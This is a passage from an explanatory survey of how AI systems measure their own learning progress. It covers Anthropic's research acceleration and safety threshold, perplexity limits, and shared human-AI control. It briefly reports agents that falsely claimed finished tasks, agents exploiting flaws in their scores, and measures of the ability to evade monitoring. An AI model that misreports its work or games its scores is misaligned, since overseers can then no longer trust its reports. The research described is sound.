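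The 80% estimate has drawn two main objections. The first concerns the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model similar to Cotra's:

software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If AI makes labour four times as productive, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, or 2.9 times as fast if the company also doubles its research compute. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a company good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The disagreement is partly about what to credit to AI, since the company may have bought the extra compute because AI made it more useful.

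The other objection is that Anthropic may simply have been catching up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their progress sped up by about the same factor. Perhaps the same change in training reached Anthropic a year later.

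Catching up would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR also considers whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If catching up were the whole explanation, Anthropic's pace should now level off. But a steady pace wouldn't settle the question, because in Cotra's account AI has to help more and more just to sustain the faster pace. The material Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI.

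### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

The exact size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. By Cotra's summary, the company meets it when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI doing research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

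According to Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

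METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

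In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that progress had already crossed it.

The policy accepts either observed or expected progress, much as learning progress can refer to past or future competence. A forecast can give a company time to prepare before research speeds up, but it is hard to check, especially when the company redacts the data behind it.

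### Should companies use perplexity instead?

Companies also disagree about what to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a simpler yardstick than a collection of benchmarks. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore track how well it predicts. The standard measures are

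loss = average of −log P(next token)

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. If it always gives the right token 25%, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. Lower figures are better.

OpenAI has calculated this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and later models, it calculated the loss on internal code kept out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits for this and other measures, and not to cross each limit until they can monitor their models well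 enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a basis for limits. For example, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. The figures below show how much this can matter, and are from Kaplan's article as collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

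| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

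Second, Kaplan objects that companies can change the figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. A company facing a limit on loss would have an incentive to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. Finally, Kaplan warns that companies under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, particularly if companies put all their effort into other kinds of training.

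Comparing companies is difficult too, because each measures loss on its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a text equally well but one splits it into twice as many tokens, that model's loss per token is half as large. Kaplan therefore compares only the trends.

Perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it reflects improvements in how efficiently companies use that power. Mowshowitz considers perplexity useful despite its faults. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

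### Do the models measure their own contribution?

People chose all these measures, and companies or outside evaluators made the estimates. No published study seems to have asked a model how much it contributed to its successor and then checked the answer. The share of research that Claude leads doesn't show how well it judges which projects are worth doing.

There is better evidence that models can choose the next step within a project. ASI-Evolve decides which design to try and explains its reasons, although a design's higher score doesn't prove the explanation was right. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Some researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggests this could change soon.

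Choosing a research direction well requires predicting which experiments will be useful. The language models that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested were poor at forecasting other research agents' progress, but a model might be better at forecasting its own. To find out, a company could have the model predict the result of each experiment it proposes, and have human researchers predict the same results. To measure how the model affects research speed, the company could randomly assign some projects to teams working without it, then compare the difference in speed with the model's own estimate.

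## The cases compared, and why demonstrations are scarce

The table answers the same four questions for each of the nine cases.

| Case | What the measurement covers | Who or what makes it | Does it change later learning? | Does the system do better with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AERA | Reliability of each rule, falls in success rates, missed deadlines | A fixed program inside the system | Yes, it sets the priority of learning | No comparison |
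| Learning progress (curious robots, MAGELLAN) | Change in prediction error or competence | The system, by a fixed formula | Yes, it guides what to practise | Yes, in small test worlds |
| Choice of variables (robot arm, grid-game agent) | Progress on each pair of variables, or usefulness of each concept | The system, by a fixed formula | Yes, it guides what to explore or keep | Selecting concepts helped; the arm's measure was never isolated |
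| Self-written problems and ARISE | Success rates, or agreement among answers | A program, a majority vote or a judge model | Yes, it shapes later practice | Usually, by a few points |
| Self-rewriting programs | Test scores of each version | The researchers' tests; some hyperagents also tracked trends | Yes, it guides which versions to edit and how | Probably, but no clean comparison |
| Self-prediction | Chance of success at a task | The language model, or a probe attached to it | Rarely | Some models chose contracts better after seeing their results |
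| Resource tracking | Tokens, tool calls, money | Mostly the harness | Rarely, it guides the present task | Mixed results |
| ASPIRE | Progress towards a vague goal | The agent, with tests it designs | Yes | No comparison, and agents rarely improved |
| AI research by AI | Pace at which models improve | Companies and outside evaluators | Possibly, through people's decisions | No comparison |

In six of the nine cases, the measurement changes what the system learns next. The best evidence that this helps comes from the cases on learning progress and self-written problems, where researchers changed how a system chose what to practice and kept most of the rest the same.

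Some systems combine several parts of self-inspection. AERA tracks its reliability and workload and uses its reliability to decide what to learn, but people chose its formulas. Some hyperagents tracked their own improvement, planned around the rounds they had left and revised how they improved, using scores from the researchers' tests. The agents in ASPIRE had to do nearly everything themselves and seldom gained from it. No system in the nine cases measures its own progress, weighs it against the resources learning uses, chooses its practice accordingly and demonstrably does better as a result.

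In *Bridging the Gap*, Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) claim more broadly that current AI lacks seven capacities, including self-monitoring, awareness of what one knows, and the ability to change how one learns. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. The cases contradict the claim in this general form, since MAGELLAN estimates its own competence and hyperagents changed how they improve themselves. The claim fits an ordinary chatbot much better than it fits AI research as a whole.

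Two experiments from autumn 2026 come closer to isolating self-inspection in agents that improve themselves. In *SelfSearch* (2026), coding agents edit their own code over a series of episodes and can read records of earlier ones. When the researchers removed the records but let the code changes accumulate, average success on software problems fell by 2.1 percentage points with a GPT model and by 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. This resembles the comparison missing for Voyager, although the records may contain more than measurements of progress.

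The agent in *Skill∞* (2026) writes instructions for particular kinds of task and also revises its own procedure for writing them. Its pass rate was 55.9% with the original procedure and 60.7% with the revised one. *Skill∞* attributes the gain to stricter self-testing. Under the revised procedure, the agent accepts a correction only if a new attempt makes progress on the failure, not merely because the new instructions mention the problem.

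Demonstrations of single parts are therefore fairly common, but few involve a system that does the whole job and include a comparison showing that self-inspection is responsible for the results.

### Why so few demonstrations exist

The fixed weights of deployed models, which Dupoux and colleagues emphasise, can't be the main reason demonstrations are scarce. They limit what a language model can do with any measurement of itself, but Voyager and the hyperagents learned by changing files and code, and the agent in Fan and colleagues' household simulation edited its own weights. AERA and the curious robots learned continually, yet the evidence for AERA is still thin.

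The cost of measurement explains more. Suppose a researcher tests two versions of an agent on separate sets of tasks and both succeed about half the time. For a difference of d between their success rates to reach two standard errors, each version needs about

number of tasks = 2/d²

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes 200 tasks per version, but detecting a difference of 2 points takes 5,000. Most of the benefits in the table are only a few points. Learning also varies from run to run, so researchers have to repeat the whole training several times to compare versions fairly, and a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000. Liu and van der Schaar add that as an agent improves, tasks that used to separate good learners from bad ones become too easy, so researchers have to keep replacing the test.

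Small gains are hard to interpret even when researchers measure them. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tests whether agents get better at data-driven research after improving themselves on one of four sciences. For two of its agents, EvoScientist and SIA-H, overall scores changed by between −1.65% and +2.24%. The largest gain came from EvoScientist after it worked on chemistry, yet that version did better than the original on 8 tasks and worse on 12. Its score rose 7.28% in physics but only 0.21% in chemistry. After working on life science, SIA-H used almost four times as many input tokens and scored slightly lower.

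A system that grades itself can also mislead itself, as many of the agents in ASPIRE did. van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't. Such an agent would record a success and move on. Even a correct measure may cover too little. In *AstronautBench*, Yu and Tian (2026) tested agents in Outer Wilds, a game whose world resets every 22 minutes, so that only the player's knowledge carries over. They measured what each agent knew, whether it had seen evidence for what it knew, and how far it got in the game. These three measures did not rise and fall together, so an agent that watched only one could easily misjudge its progress.

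Self-grading gets harder if a system becomes better at solving problems than at checking its solutions. Researchers call the benefit of checking the generation-verification gap. In a simple form,

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and its check accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 75% of the answers it keeps are right and the gap is 25 points. It then moves on to harder questions and again gets half of them right, but its check now accepts 90% of the wrong answers too. The gap is now zero, and training on the answers it keeps would reinforce as many mistakes as correct solutions.

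Liu and van der Schaar cite *Mind the Gap* (2024) as evidence that fixed self-improvement loops lose their effect in this way. The effect also depends on how the model checks its answers. On school mathematics problems, one method gave a relative gap of 7.46% for the version of Qwen-1.5 with 7 billion weights but −6.09% for the version with 14 billion, meaning that checking made the larger model's answers worse. When the models reasoned before judging, the gaps were 3.98% and 1.79%. This explanation fits R-Zero, whose majority answers became less accurate as its questions got harder, but not Absolute Zero, where a Python program checks the answers.

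People may also prefer to keep control because it takes less effort and is safer. Once someone has written an answer key, a program can use it with almost no further effort. AERA's designers deliberately kept it from rewriting the part that manages its drives. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that keeping the hyperagents' tests fixed makes the experiments more stable and safer. These preferences help explain why few researchers have built a fully self-directed learner, but not why the agents in ASPIRE did so poorly when they were free to direct themselves.

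Finally, ordinary benchmarks record how well a system did but not how it did it. *EdgeBench* (2026) criticizes many agent tests for scoring only the finished work. That score may combine several causes. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) gives an example from MemGUI-Bench. Extra attempts alone raised one agent's score by 14.9 points, while another agent lost 20.0 points when researchers removed its long-term memory but allowed the same number of attempts. Without such controls, a researcher could mistake the benefit of trying again for the benefit of learning. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* therefore recommends that researchers state what an agent keeps between tasks, what feedback it uses and what budget it has. Some agents may already benefit from self-inspection without anyone having run the comparison that would show it.

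### Must a learner control its own learning?

Liu and van der Schaar argue that a system can't keep improving if people decide in advance how it learns, for two reasons. A procedure designed for one kind of task may fail on another. For example, a method that relies on checked answers would fail for fine motor skills. A procedure may also stop working as the learner improves, just as an advanced player in a sport needs more specific coaching than the simple corrections that help a beginner. In either case, people have to redesign the procedure, so their time limits how far the system can go.

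Hyperagents provide some of the best evidence for the first reason. When Zhang and colleagues applied the original Darwin Gödel Machine to reviewing papers and designing robot rewards, its median test score on both tasks was zero until they adapted its instructions by hand. When they moved agents from the hand-adapted version to grading mathematics, 50 more rounds produced no median gain, while the transferred hyperagents improved greatly.

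The zero scores exaggerate the failure, since part of the problem was giving answers in the right format. In the experiment, people also solved the problem by rewriting some instructions. The experiment supports the claim that fixed procedures need repeated human work, which is weaker than the claim that lasting improvement is impossible without intrinsic control. Liu and van der Schaar call their observations preliminary and ask for systematic studies.

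A fixed procedure can also be more flexible than the argument implies. MAGELLAN's rule for choosing goals never changes, but it selects different goals as the agent improves. System M, the controller that Dupoux and colleagues propose, extends this idea to choosing ways of learning.

### How System M would work

System M would manage two learners. System A learns by observing and builds a model of the world. System B learns by acting and finds out which actions achieve a goal. Engineers now do System M's job, for example when they decide to switch a language model from predicting text to reinforcement learning.

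System M would not process images or movements itself. It would receive a small set of signals about how things are going:

- Signals about knowledge include prediction error, uncertainty, novelty and learning gain.
- Signals about the body include energy level and pain.
- Built-in detectors respond to important situations, such as a face looking at the learner or an object rushing towards it.

In response, System M could connect or disconnect the two learners, switch each between learning and only acting, set their targets or rewards, and replay stored experience. Suppose a kitchen robot has been watching a cook. While its prediction errors keep falling, System M keeps it watching. When they level off, System M switches the robot to trying the movements itself. If the battery runs low, System M shuts off the sensors and motors and trains both learners on the day's recordings, much as animals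 replay experiences during sleep.

The rules for these decisions would stay the same throughout the robot's life. To find them, Dupoux and colleagues propose a process modelled on evolution. A set of numbers, like genes, determines the starting state of all three systems. Systems A and B then learn during a simulated life while System M stays fixed. A fitness function written by people scores the whole life, and the search adjusts the numbers for the next one. Each life provides only one data point for the search. A million lives with a million observations each would require a trillion observations, so the simulation would have to run much faster than real time. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

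Liu and van der Schaar might object that System M is another fixed procedure that could fail when conditions change. Dupoux and colleagues answer a similar worry in a footnote. People pick up new learning strategies at school, and a fixed System M could allow this too by directing the learner's attention to teachers and letting it learn from what they say. The remaining disagreement is only about whether a system that can revise its learning rules may also revise the top level, which decides which revisions to keep. Hyperagents avoid an endless series of controllers by putting everything that edits the program inside the program, but the tests that scored them stayed outside it.

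### The case for outside measurement

On a third view, self-inspection may be unnecessary because outside measurement already sustains improvement. Language models have improved greatly while people chose their training and measured the results, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Defenders of this view can also reply to Liu and van der Schaar that an outside procedure isn't really fixed, because engineers replace it when it stops working. Engineers can also compare many models and keep tests hidden, and they don't need to trust a model's opinion of itself.

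*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) offers experimental support. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Go programming tasks and varied which model improved its harness. The score on held-out tasks rose from 18.5 with the original harness to 33.3 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved its own harness, 34.2 when the small model GPT-OSS-20B improved it, and 35.6 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The procedure for diagnosing failures seems to have mattered far more than whether the model was improving its own harness.

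Qu and colleagues found less consistent results when they compared Qwen3.8-27B's work on itself with that of outside improvers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, lowered Qwen's score on difficult science questions from 65.2% to between 54.5% and 60.6% in all four runs where it had no named benchmark. It used little more than one of the 30 hours available in each run. With feedback on a mathematics benchmark, however, it raised Qwen's score on that benchmark to 70.0%, compared with 60.0% when Qwen worked on itself. On command-line tasks with a named benchmark, Qwen scored 18.0% when it worked on itself and 13.5% when GPT-5.6 Sol did the work. Each result comes from a single run, so it isn't clear which improver is better.

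Outside measurement works where people have good tests and time to revise them. It is less useful for an agent whose work resembles no benchmark or whose tasks change faster than people can write new tests. Self-inspection might add something even where outside measurement works. Engineers could keep measuring a model from outside while the model kept track of which kinds of practice had helped it.

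### Can a test tell self-inspection from a substitute?

Dupoux and colleagues propose testing a complete autonomous learner by counting how many attempts it needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does. They would separately test whether System M switches efficiently between ways of learning when conditions change.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, objects that these tests can't distinguish the proposed mechanism from another that produces the same results. Suppose two robots each learn a game in 40 attempts. One switches from watching to playing when its prediction errors stop falling. The other follows an engineer's schedule of 20 attempts watching and 20 playing. Both get the same score, although only the first controls its own learning.

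Kalaitzidis also expects such tests to change what researchers look for. Researchers would build systems that do well on the test, then come to regard whatever those systems do as autonomous learning, and no longer notice what is missing. This differs from Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it, but the real goal is assumed to stay the same.

The best reply is that users need fast learning, whatever mechanism produces it. A home robot that learns a new kitchen in an hour is useful even if its learning follows a schedule. The test for System M is also harder to pass with a substitute than the objection implies. If the rules of the game change unpredictably, the engineer's schedule will probably switch at the wrong time, while a robot that monitors its errors can respond. Kalaitzidis also objects that System B lacks a closed loop in which actions change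 the environment and the environment changes later actions. This seems too strong, since Dupoux and colleagues define System B as learning through interaction.

But the reply doesn't rule out an outside program that monitors the same errors and signals the robot when to switch. The results would be identical, so the objection still applies to any claim about what controls the learning. Kalaitzidis suggests interrupting the feedback that a system is supposed to use and comparing its choices with those of an externally controlled system. He would treat a difference between the two systems' choices as evidence that the choices originate inside the system being tested. But a difference alone isn't enough, because a system that chose at random would also differ.

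### Intact, removed and falsified measurements

A more informative experiment would change the measurements and leave the learner alone. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes a general method of this kind, in which researchers disturb an agent to find out whether it really monitors and controls itself. For self-inspection, an experiment could give three copies of an agent the same model, harness, practice problems and total budget:

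1. One copy keeps an accurate record of its success rates and the cost of its practice.
2. Another receives neutral text of the same length in place of the record. It can spend whatever it saves on measurement on extra practice.
3. The last receives a false record that looks plausible. For example, its success rate in geometry appears under algebra, and the other way round.

The researchers would record what each copy chooses to practise, then give them all a held-out test. The scores below are invented to show how one could interpret the results.

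| Accurate record | No record | False record | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 45 | The agent uses its record, and accurate measurements help |
| 52 | 52 | 52 | The agent ignores its record, or its choices make no difference |
| 60 | 52 | 60 | Having a record helps, but its content doesn't matter |
| 52 | 52 | 45 | The agent trusts its record but gains nothing from accurate measurements |

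The false record matters because removing information can change an agent's behaviour for unrelated reasons. In Nabi and colleagues' budget experiment, even a neutral sentence raised the success rate. The researchers should also shuffle the record several ways, since Pappalardo and colleagues found that a shuffled map of skills can remain useful by chance.

A fourth copy could follow the same sequence of practice that the first one chose, without any record of its own. If it did just as well, the benefit would come from the practice order, and an outside scheduler could supply that order. If it did worse, the first copy probably gained from matching its practice to its own successes and failures, which would differ from the fourth copy's even with identical training settings. To test Liu and van der Schaar's argument, the researchers could change the type of problem halfway through and add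 a copy that practices on a well-tuned fixed schedule. If the argument is right, this copy should fall behind after the change.

Nobody seems to have published the full experiment. It would take a lot of computation, because each version would need many complete training runs to reveal a difference of a few points. Researchers could start with a small system such as MAGELLAN, where they can swap the competence estimates between goals without changing anything else.

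### Sharing control between people and systems

Every position in this dispute allows people and AI systems to share control. Even Liu and van der Schaar, who make the strongest case for intrinsic control, think complete autonomy would be impractical. An agent left to itself might get stuck in unproductive practice or develop in ways that conflict with human values. Full human control is also impractical, because people can't design and monitor every step of every system's learning.

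They describe three ways to share the work. People and agents can oversee progress together and divide the tasks according to what each does well. People can set the broad goals and limits and leave the agent to manage its learning within them. Or people can start with most of the control and give the agent more of it as it proves capable and trustworthy.

The cases suggest how people and AI systems could divide the work. Systems already choose useful practice problems in some settings, and they can examine far more of their own failures than a person could. They are much worse at designing trustworthy tests of their progress. People can therefore set the total budget and keep some tests hidden from the agent, including tests of abilities it isn't trying to improve. Fan and colleagues' household agent worked roughly this way.

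Safety is another reason for people to keep some control. Dupoux and colleagues expect a conflict between adaptability and controllability, because a learner with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended goals. They also warn that a learner driven by internal signals may pursue the signals at the expense of what they stand for, as animals do in addiction. They suggest that people should be able to audit System M and intervene in it. Zhang and colleagues hid their tests from the hyperagents but acknowledge that an agent could still exploit flaws in the scores it trains on.

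A gradual handover needs some evidence that the agent is ready. Before each round of practice, the agent could predict how much it will improve and what the round will cost, and people could compare those predictions with its score on the hidden test and the actual bill. If an agent repeatedly predicts a gain of five points and gains one, its plans should still need human approval. If its predictions are accurate across different subjects, people could let it spend more before the next check.
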